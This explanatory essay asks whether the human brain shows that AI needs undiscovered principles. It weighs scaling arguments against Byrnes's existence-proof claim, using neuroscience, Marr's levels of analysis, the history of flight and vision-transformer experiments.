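# Does the human brain show that intelligence depends on principles not yet discovered?

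## Brains, artificial neural networks and the question between them

The human brain is the one undisputed case of general intelligence, and nobody fully understands how it learns. Artificial neural networks, the programs behind most of today's AI, borrow a few ideas from the brain but leave out a great deal. Researchers disagree about whether networks need something that was left out to match human intelligence, or whether the present kind will match it once companies make them large enough and train them long enough.

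In December 2025 Adam Marblestone, a former member of Google DeepMind's neuroscience team who now runs the research organisation Convergent Research, discussed the question with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*. Patel was puzzled that language models train on far more data than any person encounters and still, in his view, have a small fraction of a person's abilities. Marblestone was more tentative than the title and did not claim to know what the brain does differently. He suspected that evolution built many specific training signals into it, and he wanted better neuroscience tools to find out.

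Two months later Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, took nearly the opposite position in a conversation with Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Amodei restated a hypothesis he first wrote down in 2017, that a few ingredients determine how capable a system becomes: computing power, the amount and breadth of the data, the length of training, an objective that keeps driving improvement at any scale, and numerical stability during training. He said that clever new methods do not matter very much. He granted that people learn from far fewer words than a language model does and called this "a genuine puzzle", but guessed that it probably makes no difference. The two men largely agree about what they observe but disagree about what it implies.

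Neuroscientists are divided in this dispute, and so are AI companies. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* lists Yann LeCun, a leading scientist at Meta until 2025, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, among those who doubt that scaling is enough, though it acknowledges that there is little hard evidence of scaling running out. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has bet that there is an undiscovered network design that would be as big a gain as the one behind today's language models. In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus takes this as an admission that scaling alone won't produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of people's cognitive work. But the words Marcus quotes don't go as far as his headline, since a much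 better design could exist without being necessary for AGI.

### Neurons, the cortex and what lies beneath it

A neuron is a cell that passes signals to other cells. It receives signals on branching arms called dendrites. When these signals excite it enough, it fires, sending an electrical pulse down a long fiber called the axon to the axon's endings. The endings meet other cells at junctions called synapses, where the pulse releases molecules that cross the gap and make the receiving neuron more or less likely to fire. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) puts the human brain at 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections, or a little over a thousand connections per neuron.

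A brain stores much of what it learns in the strength of its synapses. The psychologist Donald Hebb argued in 1949 that pathways grow stronger with use and weaker without it. But connection strength is only part of how a nervous system works. A neuron can also carry information in how fast it fires, as well as in whether it fires. For example, maggots have a cell, with 130 inputs and 200 outputs, that fires faster the further the animal's body stretches. Slower-acting chemicals called neuromodulators also spread across whole regions and change how the neurons there behave for seconds or minutes.

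The cortex is the folded outer sheet of the brain, six layers of cells deep, and it does much of the brain's learning. Different areas deal with sight, hearing, movement or language, but the tissue has broadly the same structure throughout, so some researchers suspect that the whole sheet uses a single learning method. The layers of an artificial network correspond more closely to the connections between cortical areas than to the six layers of cells at any one spot, as Marblestone explained to Patel.

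The brainstem and hypothalamus, which lie beneath the cortex, regulate breathing, hunger and other bodily needs and control inborn reactions such as flinching. The brainstem has its own visual centre, the superior colliculus, which can detect a face or a threat before the cortex has processed the image. The amygdala learns to predict inborn reactions from other cues, so the word "spider" alone may make someone tense. The basal ganglia help to select actions, the thalamus relays signals to the cortex and between its parts, and the hippocampus, on the inner side of the temporal lobe, is central to forming memories of events. Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, calls the mainly innate parts that supply drives and rewards, above all the hypothalamus and brainstem, the "steering subsystem". Marblestone's hunch about training signals draws heavily on Byrnes's scheme.

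### How an artificial network computes and learns

An artificial neuron is a line of arithmetic. It multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and puts the total through a simple function. Take a neuron with inputs 2 and 3, weights 0.5 and −0.2, and a bias of 0.1:

2 × 0.5 + 3 × (−0.2) + 0.1 = 0.5

A common choice of function turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so the output here is 0.5. With a second input of 6, the total would be −0.1 and the output zero. A positive weight acts roughly like a synapse that excites the next cell, and a negative weight like one that inhibits it. The likeness is loose, since according to Quanta Magazine it takes a network of five to eight layers of such units to match the complexity of one living neuron.

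Learning means changing the weights. Suppose the right output was 1, so the output of 0.5 was too low by 0.5. A small increase in the first weight raises the output by twice as much, because that weight multiplies an input of 2. A small increase in the second weight raises it by three times as much, and an increase in the bias raises it by the same amount. Training therefore adjusts all three in the proportion 2 : 3 : 1. Adding 0.02, 0.03 and 0.01 gives weights of 0.52 and −0.17 and a bias of 0.11, and the output rises to 0.64. More steps like this bring it closer to 1.

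For a single neuron, it is easy to calculate how changing each weight would change the error. This is harder in a network with many layers, because a weight near the input affects the final error only through the layers after it. Working out which connections to change, and by how much, is called the credit assignment problem. Backpropagation solves it for artificial networks. It starts from the error at the output and works backwards layer by layer, multiplying together how strongly each quantity influenced the next, to calculate how changing each weight would change the error. Deep learning trains many-layered networks by adjusting their weights to reduce an error, nearly always with backpropagation. Whether the cortex does anything similar is an open question.

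Most large language models use a network design called the transformer. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its central operation, attention, scores how strongly each pair of tokens in a text is related. In "the nurse thanked the driver because he had waited", a trained network can give "he" and "driver" a high score and pass information between them. Older designs processed a sentence one word at a time and carried a running memory forward, whereas a transformer has access to the whole passage at once and marks each token with its position.

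A language model's weights start as random numbers. During pretraining, engineers train it on trillions of tokens of text. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and backpropagation adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. The model then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks such as solving a mathematics problem or writing a program that has to pass a test. Training makes the steps of successful attempts more likely. In the simple form that Patel described to Marblestone, it reinforces every token of a successful attempt equally, including those in wasted steps.

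The context window is the text that a model can take into account at one time, including its own output so far. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists a window of one million tokens for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026. A model can pick up a pattern inside this window without any change to its weights. Amodei told Patel that an early language model, given a list of house sizes and prices, would continue the list by a rough linear regression, though it had never seen those figures. But Zador, Fellous and colleagues point out in *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) that most deployed systems learn nothing lasting from experience once training ends.

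### A shared beginning

Artificial neural networks began as a theory of the brain. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts observed that a neuron either fires or does not, and reasoned that propositional logic could therefore describe nervous activity (quoted in Discover). For example, a unit that fires only when both its inputs fire computes "and". Their paper was the only work John von Neumann cited in his 1945 design for the digital computer. The science historian Matthew Cobb told Quanta Magazine that, as biology, the scheme was "complete rubbish", because nervous systems are not wired that way.

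McCulloch and Pitts had described units that calculate. Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, which the US Navy presented in 1958, could also learn. It classified punched cards by whether their holes were on the left or the right, and adjusted its weights according to whether the answer was correct, a method that drew partly on Hebb's ideas. Computing power and money then ran short, and most computer scientists went back to writing explicit instructions. In the meantime, another major idea came from neuroscience. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from the visual cortex of cats and found that successive stages of cells respond to increasingly complex features. Engineers later used a simplified version of this arrangement in convolutional networks, which recognise objects in pictures.

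Neuroscience's influence on later advances is harder to trace. Backpropagation, which Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues made widely known in 1986, did not come directly from any finding about the brain. Engineers built networks of dozens or hundreds of layers only in the 2010s, when they learned to run many calculations in parallel on suitable chips. The transformer followed in 2017, and its origins are disputed. Zador and colleagues trace its attention mechanism to the principle that the cortex allocates its resources selectively to relevant inputs. The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* rejects the comparison, arguing that attention in a transformer scores relationships between words, has little to do with expectation or will, and requires multiplying two sets of activity by each other, which is awkward for neurons.

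The Transmitter has the stronger argument because it compares the mechanisms themselves, whereas selective use of resources is so broad an idea that an engineer could have reached it without neuroscience. That weakens a common argument for a missing principle, which is that AI's great advances came from the brain and the next will too. The early advances did in good part, but the one that produced today's language models drew much less on the brain. Still, a field can progress for a decade without neuroscience and later run into a problem that brains have solved.

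### What current systems can do, and why forecasters care

By late 2026 the strongest systems do a good deal of expert work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* has a reported score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said at the model's launch that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI's own measurements also show where people are still needed. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the estimated share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents finish on their own rises from 23% in March to 46% in October, and for four-to-eight-hour tasks from 13% to 35%. The agents succeeded at 79% of the work of monitoring training runs but only 25% of writing code for the systems that serve the models. Reliability lags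 too. GPT-6.2 Astra, launched on 17 November, answered 62.5% of the questions in a spreadsheet analysis test correctly on all five attempts, according to an OpenAI figure in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Results in physical work are even more uneven. On working production lines at Mercedes-Benz, robots running Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 succeeded 96% of the time at sorting parts, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports, yet Zador and colleagues wrote in October that no existing system could make an omelette in an unfamiliar kitchen. Both statements can be true because a production line is far more predictable than an unfamiliar kitchen.

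Zador and colleagues regard AI's weakness in the physical world, its lack of learning after training, and its heavy use of energy and data as design flaws that scaling alone is unlikely to fix. Amodei expects broader training of the present kind to keep widening what models can do. This disagreement matters greatly for predicting when AGI will arrive. If present methods suffice, the date depends on how fast companies add chips, data and training time, and forecasters can extend those trends. Amodei's 90% confidence that AI will amount to a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years rests on this sort of reasoning. If a principle is missing, someone also has to discover it, and forecasters have no trend from which to predict an unknown discovery. The extra wait might be short. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* argues that the computing power to exploit a new method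 would already be in place.

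## What an undiscovered principle of intelligence would be

A principle of intelligence is a general rule of learning or organisation that explains an ability without referring to the tissue or chip that carries it out. Backpropagation qualifies because it applies to pictures as well as text and can run on any computer.

Much of what separates a brain from a language model is not a principle in this sense. The molecules that cross a synapse are a biological detail, unless someone can say what job they do and how another material could do it. The brain's huge number of neurons is a matter of size, and a company can enlarge a network without learning anything new about intelligence. A child's years of handling objects and watching people are training data, and existing methods might learn from that data if engineers could record it. A calculator attached to a language model is an engineering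 add-on that improves the model's arithmetic without changing how it learns.

But an add-on can turn out to contain a principle. Chain of thought, in which a language model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, began as a way of wording prompts, and companies later trained models to do it unprompted. *From generative AI to the brain* (Gros, 2025) describes a general rule that may explain why it helps. The intermediate text should keep as little as possible of the question's wording and as much as possible of what bears on the answer. In information theory's notation, good thoughts T make I(X;T) small and I(T;Y) large, where X is the question, Y is the answer and I measures how much one thing reveals about another. The rule isn't specific to transformers, so it could hold for people too, but Gros leaves that question open.

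### Marr's three levels

In *Vision*, the neuroscientist David Marr (1982) argued that a full understanding of any information-processing machine has to cover three levels. The top level, which he called computational theory, covers what the machine does and why. In his example, a supermarket cash register adds because only addition meets all the conditions for a fair bill: buying nothing costs nothing, returning an item cancels its price, and the total doesn't depend on the order of the goods or on whether the shopper pays for them in two piles.

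The middle level is the method, which consists of a way of writing the numbers and an algorithm for combining them, such as adding the rightmost digits first and carrying. A machine that uses binary numbers reaches the same total by different steps. The bottom level is the physical device. A register made of transistors can follow the same algorithm as a child with a pencil, and two engineers once used Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set, to build a computer that plays perfect tic-tac-toe.

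Marr's scheme left out learning, so in *The Levels of Understanding framework, revised* (2012), his collaborator Tomaso Poggio added learning and evolution as two further levels on top. Keith Nishihara, who had also worked with Marr, replied that learning has a theory, an algorithm and a mechanism of its own. Nishihara's version is easier to apply. Credit assignment, for instance, is a problem for any learner with many connections, and backpropagation is one algorithm for solving it. The mechanism is chips in a data centre and synapses in the brain, whatever algorithm the brain uses.

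A principle of intelligence belongs to the level of the problem or the algorithm, never the device. Which level it belongs to greatly affects how much anyone can claim for it. If general intelligence requires solving a particular problem, every intelligent system has to solve it. But most problems can be solved by several algorithms, so finding one of them in the brain does not rule out the rest. For example, experiments on human perception convinced Marr and Poggio that the brain did not use their first algorithm for matching the two eyes' images, so they replaced the algorithm but kept their account of the problem.

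The brain's algorithms may also depend partly on its materials. Marr observed that a brain has far more connections than cells because biological wires are easy to make and can grow in three dimensions, whereas a conventional computer has about as many connections as logic gates. Having so many connections favours methods that do many things at once. So an algorithm that neuroscientists find in the cortex might be a good way to produce intelligence in general, or only in living tissue.

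### Undiscovered, unscaled and unexplained

People who say that nobody understands intelligence may mean any of three things about its principles. A principle may be undiscovered, meaning nobody has thought of it. It may be unscaled, meaning researchers have published it but nobody has made it work in a large system. Or it may be unexplained, meaning engineers use it every day but cannot say why it works so well.

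A known idea that hasn't been scaled up is easy to mistake for an undiscovered one. Engineers first used deep convolutional networks commercially in the 1990s, as Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023) recount in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, but interest in them became widespread again only in 2012, when one called AlexNet succeeded in the ImageNet contest for recognising objects in photographs. Papers from 1989 had already described the idea, so someone looking for the missing principle of machine vision in 2005 could have found it there.

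Poggio and Gabrieli (2026), in *The Missing Foundations of Intelligence*, compare today's AI to electricity between Volta's work in 1800 and Maxwell's theory in 1864, when people could build useful devices but had no theory of them. They propose two principles that could help supply the missing theory. One, sparse compositionality, is the idea that the functions worth learning consist of small functions, each with only a few inputs. For a function of eight inputs, each with ten possible values, a table of all the answers has 100 million entries. If the function combines its inputs in pairs, like a knockout tournament with eight players, seven tables of 100 entries are enough, provided each intermediate result also has ten possible values. The successive layers of a deep network can mirror that structure.

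*Position* (Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues, 2025), which Poggio co-wrote, argues that every function a computer can calculate efficiently has this property. This is a strong result, but its breadth weakens the explanation, because it also covers functions for scrambling messages that cryptographers design so that nobody can learn them from examples. A compact solution may exist without training ever finding it, and Danhofer and colleagues list this as an open problem.

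Poggio and Gabrieli's other principle, genericity, is meant to fill this gap. It is their conjecture that real-world functions have strong simple components, such as an overall linear trend, which training can pick up first. Surya Ganguli (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intelligence*, offers a different explanation of why training seldom gets stuck, based on the number of weights. Training gets stuck at a point where every small change increases the error. If the error were as likely to rise as to fall in each direction, a point in 20 dimensions would have about one chance in a million of the error rising in all of them, and a large network has billions of dimensions, one for each weight. Real networks are not that random, but the reasoning makes it plausible that some small change would still reduce the error at most bad solutions.

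Ganguli writes that "we hardly understand" how AI works, while Gros credits its success to clearly defined principles. Both can be right, because engineers know exactly how they train a model but know much less about why the trained model has the abilities it does.

That kind of ignorance need not slow progress. Poggio observed in 2012 that engineers who know how to make a machine learn can reproduce an ability without understanding the algorithms the machine ends up using. In the same note he called deep learning "likely to be just a distraction", because it had no theory of which functions a network should compute. He was right that the theory was missing, but the field made rapid progress without it. Poggio and Gabrieli now say that progress by brute force is probably unsustainable, but they give no measurements to support this. Their own comparison suggests otherwise, since companies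 ran telegraph lines for years before Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism. A theory might still make AI more reliable, which is the other reason they give for wanting one.

### Necessary, or only cheaper

The necessity claim is that no system lacking a given principle can reach human-level generality. The weaker efficiency claim is that such systems can reach it but need far more data, computation or energy. A single system that reached human-level generality without the principle would refute the necessity claim. Comparing brains with current machines is not enough to support that claim, because a machine that lacks both the principle and human-level generality might still reach that generality some other way.

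Writers often offer evidence for the efficiency claim as if it supported the necessity claim. Ganguli estimates that a large language model trains on about 10 trillion words, while a person meets about 100 million, and that training a model takes tens of megawatts, while a brain runs on 20 watts. He also says that the kind of generalisation that took physics from Newton to Einstein "remains uniquely human". The figures concern only efficiency, since a machine could use a million times a brain's power and still do the same work. The remark about generalisation does concern an ability, but what machines had not done by early 2026 is a poor guide to what they cannot do. Ganguli himself mostly concludes only that neuroscience could make AI more efficient and robust. Zador and colleagues also mix the two claims when they list AI's heavy use of energy and data, which is a matter of efficiency,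 alongside its clumsiness in the physical world, which is a missing ability.

In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, Daniel Kokotajlo objects to the common argument that transformative AI is not near because the brain has some important property that nobody knows how to give to AI. He argues that even if a simple network ten times the size of a brain could do everything a brain does, evolution would still have produced the intricate, economical brain that people have. A bigger brain uses more energy and makes birth harder, and a longer childhood means more exposure to predators. We should therefore expect the brain to be economical whether or not intelligence depends on that economy.

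The argument must show that AI needs the property and that researchers will not find it soon after they have enough computing power. Kokotajlo sketched such an argument for learning from little data. Running a company provides far fewer examples to learn from than working in a call centre. A machine that learned management slowly would make expensive mistakes, and its lessons might be out of date by the time it had learned them. An efficiency gap becomes a barrier when nobody can buy more of the scarce resource. Kokotajlo did not accept even this version, because he had not checked its premises and suspected that some were false. His standard for transformative AI was also easier to meet than AGI, since he counted a powerful research tool even if it fell short of people in other ways.

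### What flight required

Marr compared studying perception through neurons alone to studying bird flight through feathers alone. Feathers make sense only to someone who knows some aerodynamics. The history of flight is a useful example because the problem has been solved, so it is now clear which features of birds mattered.

Birds get both lift and forward motion from beating their wings, so early builders gave their machines flapping wings. According to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, George Cayley was the first to identify the four forces on a flying machine (weight, lift, drag and thrust) and to explain lift and thrust in engineering terms. Once he had separated lift from thrust, a machine no longer needed to flap. His papers, reproduced in *Writings of Sir George Cayley* (The Invention of the Airplane), outline a craft with fixed wings, separate propulsion and a tail. The principle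 is that a wing moving through the air produces lift. Flapping is one way to produce that lift, and feathers are one material a wing can be made of.

Even lift is necessary only for some kinds of flight. A blimp floats because it is lighter than the air it displaces, and a rocket rises by expelling exhaust. Both share with an aeroplane an upward force great enough to overcome their weight, but that requirement is hardly more than a statement of the problem. A claim that a principle is necessary therefore depends on how its author describes the ability, and it is safest when the principle is little more than a restatement of the problem.

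AI researchers have drawn opposite lessons from this history. *brains planes blimps and algorithms* stresses that the Wright brothers studied birds, developed simple models of lift and tested them in wind tunnels, and that their machine had wings, making it more like a bird than a blimp. Kokotajlo stresses engines. He and an assistant collected figures on engine power per unit of weight and found that powered flight arrived at about the time engines matched bird muscle. He thinks the Wrights' insight determined who flew first but not the decade in which it happened, and that even very simple designs would have flown with engines a hundred times more powerful. He also found that researchers still lacked a full theory of flapping flight more than a century after the first aeroplane.

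But his graph cannot show that engines were enough. Cayley published his papers in 1809 and 1810, more than ninety years before the Wrights flew, so the principle was already in print when good engines appeared. In the terms used above, it was unscaled. Kokotajlo grants that a stronger engine would not have made Leonardo da Vinci's flying machine work, and he considers the whole precedent weak evidence. The analogy does not establish whether today's AI researchers are in the position of Cayley's successors, who knew how wings work and needed better engines, or of his predecessors, who had the wrong machine.

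### Convolution and the vision transformer

Machine vision provides a cleaner test, because researchers have built the same ability with and without the supposed principle. A convolutional network slides a small grid of weights, say three by three, across a picture and checks for the same pattern at every position. The design assumes that nearby pixels belong together and that a pattern matters in the same way wherever it appears. These assumptions let the network use a grid of nine weights, where a unit that takes in every pixel of a black-and-white picture 224 pixels square needs 50,176. Engineers took the idea from Hubel and Wiesel's work on the visual cortex, and convolutional networks dominated the standard tests of computer vision for almost a decade.

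In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) removed nearly all of this structure. They cut each picture into square patches, treated the patches like words in a sentence, and fed them to a standard transformer. A picture 224 pixels square gives 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. When training began, the network had no information about which patches were neighbours, and it could combine information from any two patches from the first layer.

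The team trained networks on collections of 1.3 million, 14 million and 303 million labelled pictures, then tested the networks on ImageNet. After training on the smallest collection, the transformers scored a few percentage points below convolutional networks of similar size. On the larger collections they caught up and went ahead. With 303 million pictures, the largest transformer classified 88.55% of the test images correctly, against 87.54% for a large convolutional network trained on the same pictures, and it used about a quarter of the computation. When the team trained on random samples of the largest collection, one transformer did much worse than a comparable convolutional network if both had 9 million pictures, but better if they had 90 million or more.

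The transformer learned some of the structure its designers had left out. Its codes for each patch's position came to reflect rows and columns, and parts of its early layers attended mainly to nearby patches, much as a convolution does. The experiment therefore refuted the claim that engineers have to build this structure in, but it did not show that a vision system can work without it, since this one seems to have acquired part of it from data.

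Later work also showed that convolutional networks can perform about as well as vision transformers. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) presented a purely convolutional network that competed with leading vision transformers. Smith and colleagues then trained convolutional networks on about 4 billion pictures. Their best one scored 90.4% on ImageNet, while a vision transformer that they estimated took a similar amount of computation had scored 90.2%. They concluded that data and computing power matter most for any "sensibly designed" model, meaning one that is expressive enough and passes error signals stably through its layers.

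Convolution therefore made learning more efficient but was not necessary. Its built-in assumptions helped when pictures were scarce and made little difference when they were plentiful. But these experiments cover only one ability, and all of the main networks learned by backpropagation from labelled pictures, so the comparison does not test whether a general intelligence could do without backpropagation or would need something more.

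### A collection without a core

Intelligence might be a collection of mechanisms that evolution accumulated one by one, with no single principle that explains them all. Marr described a small example in the housefly, which steers by about five independent visual systems, each of them fast and rigid. One makes it land whenever the view ahead expands quickly enough. Another turns it towards moving objects that look small, whether they are flies a few inches away or elephants a hundred yards off. Marr thought it extremely unlikely that the fly has any representation of the world around it. Human vision is much more general, but it too contains special-purpose mechanisms, such as the one that makes people blink when something comes at their heads.

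Brain injuries provide similar evidence because an injury, like an ablation, removes one part and lets researchers see which ability is lost with it. Marr was struck by a lecture in which Elizabeth Warrington described two groups of patients. Those with damage to the right parietal lobe could recognise a bucket from the side but denied that it could be one when they saw it from above. Those with damage on the left often could not name an object or say what it was for, yet they perceived its shape even from odd angles. Each injury took away one ability and spared another, as one would expect of a collection of separate parts.

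Separate abilities do not prove separate principles, however, because the same learning rule could have shaped both regions from different inputs. Some researchers suspect this is true of the whole cortex. The brain's larger divisions are better evidence for several principles. Ganguli points out that the cortex, basal ganglia, thalamus and cerebellum each have their own learning rules, and that vertebrates have kept this arrangement through 500 million years of evolution. Byrnes, by contrast, expects to find a "simple(ish) core of intelligence".

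If intelligence has no core, nobody can show that intelligence as a whole depends on one missing principle. Researchers could show at most that a particular ability needs a particular mechanism, and an AI without that mechanism might do nearly everything else. No single discovery would then complete AGI, and the lack of one would not delay most of its development.

Some of what AI lacks might be built-in knowledge rather than a mechanism. Poggio argued in 2012 that people learn so well partly because evolution gave them a huge stock of knowledge and assumptions, and not only because their learning algorithms are better. A general learner may be able to acquire such a stock from data, as the vision transformer learned the layout of a picture. So even if the brain is a collection of special mechanisms, engineers might have to design only those that a general learner couldn't acquire from any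 data they can obtain.

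## The brain as an existence proof

In June 2025 Steven Byrnes published *Foom & Doom 1*, an essay that predicts a sudden jump from unimpressive AI to AI far beyond human ability. The prediction depends on a short argument about the human brain, which he calls an existence proof: a working case that shows something to be possible without showing how to do it. In steps, the argument runs:

1. Human brains achieve general intelligence.
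2. The brain's learning method is compact enough for the genome to specify.
3. Nobody knows how the cortex works, since no theory of it yields a simulation with the cortex's abilities.
4. Large language models will never reach the same abilities.
5. So a powerful learning method remains undiscovered.

Byrnes calls this method the "simple(ish) core of intelligence". He observes that about 8 billion people share basically one brain design, and that someone who wants to take up industrial design or pilot a new remote-controlled robot practises and works it out, without anyone having to redesign their brain. In his view language models lack this core, and companies make up for it with huge amounts of computing power and tedious engineering.

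Byrnes is arguing that a principle remains to be discovered, rather than that a known one needs to be scaled up. His claim is narrower than saying the brain's method is necessary, because he rules out only language models (including those that process images, use tools or receive further training) and leaves open whether some other system could manage without that method. If he is right, the companies that spend the most on AI are improving the wrong kind of system.

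### A genome of 750 megabytes

DNA has four letters, so each letter carries two bits of information. The human genome is about 3 billion letters long:

3 × 10⁹ letters × 2 bits = 6 × 10⁹ bits ≈ 750 megabytes

A list of the brain's connections would need far more space. It takes 37 bits to pick out one neuron among 86 billion, and the brain has about 100 trillion synapses. Recording only which neuron each synapse leads to would take

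10¹⁴ synapses × 37 bits = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits ≈ 460 terabytes

That is about 600,000 times the capacity of the genome, which also has to specify the rest of the body. A worm with a few hundred neurons could inherit a complete wiring list, but *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* explains that larger brains need rules that lay out whole regions at once. The main visual area of the human cortex has about 200 million neurons, yet it may need no more instructions than a much smaller region, because the same pattern repeats across it.

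Anthony Zador, the neuroscientist who co-wrote *NeuroAI and Beyond*, named this limit the "genomic bottleneck" in *A Critique of Pure Learning* (2019), but he drew a different lesson from it than Byrnes does. Spiders can hunt from birth and a colt walks within hours, so Zador thinks that much of what passes through the bottleneck consists of rules for building circuits that work with little or no experience. He and his colleagues later tried this out on artificial networks by replacing a trained network's table of weights with a much smaller network that generates the weights from a short label for each neuron. In several standard designs, the small network was at least hundreds of times smaller than the table, and the network it generated could perform nearly as well as the original before any training.

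So a small genome is compatible with a general learner that starts almost empty, but also with a brain full of inborn skills in compressed form. Byrnes's argument requires the general learner, and the calculation alone doesn't establish that the brain is one.

Compactness also doesn't distinguish brains from language models. The genome corresponds to the program that trains a model, and an adult's synapses correspond to the trained weights. In a long reply to *Foom & Doom 1*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated that a 30-page guide could convey the simple core of modern language models. At 3,000 characters a page, that is about 90 kilobytes. Another commenter guessed that only a megabyte of the genome codes for the brain, which is still about eleven times the length of the guide. The guide relies on a lot of existing software, and the same commenter thought that the code in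 a data centre running language models probably exceeds a gigabyte. But a genome also relies on an existing living cell.

By this measure the transformer is the simpler of the two. One reader found Byrnes's argument incoherent, since he argues for a core simpler than language models by pointing to a brain that is messier than they are. Byrnes replies that most of the mess is irrelevant. For example, something in the brain determines exactly which muscles to contract in order to vomit, and nobody has to reverse-engineer that to build AGI. This reply is fair but partial. Greenblatt still thought that the parts of the brain that learn from scratch are more complex than a language model's learning algorithm, and Byrnes's essay contains no measurement that would settle the question.

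A genome of 750 megabytes still leaves room for a lot of complexity. One per cent of it could hold about eighty texts the length of Greenblatt's guide. One commenter suggested that the brain might combine some 20 separate innovations, each hard to discover, and these would fit easily within the limit. When another reader pressed Byrnes on the genome, he replied that it was not his best evidence. He gives more weight to the uniformity of the cortex.

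### One sheet of tissue, one learning method

In the 1950s the neurophysiologist Vernon Mountcastle found that neurons stacked in a narrow column through the cat's cortex respond to the same kind of touch on about the same part of the body. In 1978 he proposed that such columns carry out the same basic operation everywhere in the cortex. On this view, visual cortex deals with sight and auditory cortex with hearing because of where their inputs come from and where their outputs go. Byrnes similarly proposes that the human cortex consists of about 100 million repeating units, and that the whole cortex is more or less one learning algorithm that starts from random connections.

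In *"Learning from scratch" in the brain*, Byrnes argues that the cortex begins life with almost no useful content. He gives four lines of evidence, including cortical uniformity and data on newborns, but he wasn't sure whether neuroscientists in general would agree with him. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes cortical uniformity as a popular idea in the field, though it could be popular as a rough guide without many people taking it literally.

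Evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides and John Tooby hold nearly the opposite view. They see the mind as a collection of specialised programs that evolution designed for particular jobs, such as recognising faces or choosing a mate. Nearly every brain does the same work in the same places, and *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* acknowledges that this seems at first to support them. But people's eyes, ears and nerves are also in the same places, so a general learner would develop a similar layout in each person. Testing the two views requires changing the input and seeing whether the cortex changes with it.

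Mriganka Sur's group at MIT operated on newborn ferrets so that nerve fibres from the eyes grew into the part of the thalamus that normally passes sound to the cortex. The auditory cortex then received visual signals. In 2000 the group reported that cells there had become tuned to edges at particular angles, like the cells that Hubel and Wiesel found in the visual cortex of cats.

The ferrets could also use these signals. The group rewired only one side of each brain. They used the normal side to train the animals to go to one spout when they saw a light and another when they heard a sound. They then showed a light where only the rewired side could detect it, and the ferrets went to the spout for lights. The ferrets saw less well with rewired cortex than with ordinary visual cortex. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* suggests that crude surgery may be the cause, though a real difference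 between the two tissues would explain the result equally well.

Human brains show similar flexibility without surgery. Some blind people find their way by clicking their tongues and listening for echoes, and scans show that they process these echoes largely in cortex that would otherwise handle sight.

These findings are good evidence that a piece of cortex acquires much of its function from its input, but much weaker evidence about how it learns. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* reports that many different learning algorithms will produce cortex-like features if they receive suitable images or sounds, and takes this to support the idea of one cortical algorithm. But if many algorithms produce edge detectors, we can't infer which one produced those in a ferret's auditory cortex. It might be an unknown algorithm or one related to backpropagation.

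The uniformity is also only approximate. The motor cortex has hardly any of layer four, which in sensory areas receives much of the input from the thalamus. The main visual area has a much higher density of neurons than other areas, and in monkeys and people the large neurons at the front of the brain have many more synapses than those at the back. Genes begin to mark out the areas before the senses deliver much information. These differences are compatible with a common learning method, since an engineer can make one layer of a network wider than another and train both with backpropagation. But they leave open how much of the cortex's ability comes from the shared method and how much from local adjustments made by evolution.

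Parts of the brain outside the cortex also learn. If a tone sounds just before each puff of air at an animal's eye, the animal learns to blink at the tone. A commenter under *Foom & Doom 1* pointed out that damage studies show this learning depends on the cerebellum, a separate structure at the back of the brain. If there is a gap between the tone and the puff, the animal also needs its hippocampus and part of its frontal cortex. Learned fear depends on the amygdala. Byrnes grants in a footnote that the cortex works together with the thalamus, basal ganglia and other parts. Another commenter, who had built models of the basal ganglia, thought the cortex does roughly the same type of thing as a transformer and expected the important difference to lie in everything beneath the cortex. So someone can agree with Byrnes that the brain has an ingredient language models lack but disagree about where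 it is.

Even if the cortex does use one method for everything, transformers come close to doing the same. The vision transformer of Dosovitskiy and colleagues used nearly the same network for pictures that others had built for text. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, written when deep learning was succeeding at vision, speech recognition and Atari games, shares Byrnes's premises of a small genome and a uniform cortex but makes a very different forecast. It treats simple learning algorithms on fast hardware as a path to AGI, and perhaps the only one. Uniformity makes it more likely that some general learning method is enough for human intelligence, but it doesn't help to decide whether engineers already have such a method.

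### Three times as many neurons as a chimpanzee

Byrnes also argues from evolution. The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated only about six or seven million years ago, and he reasons that the brain can't have changed much since. Yet humans went on to invent farming, science and rockets without further changes to their brains, and these have no obvious connection to life on the African savannah. Because evolution can't have prepared the brain for rockets, he infers that its method must be general.

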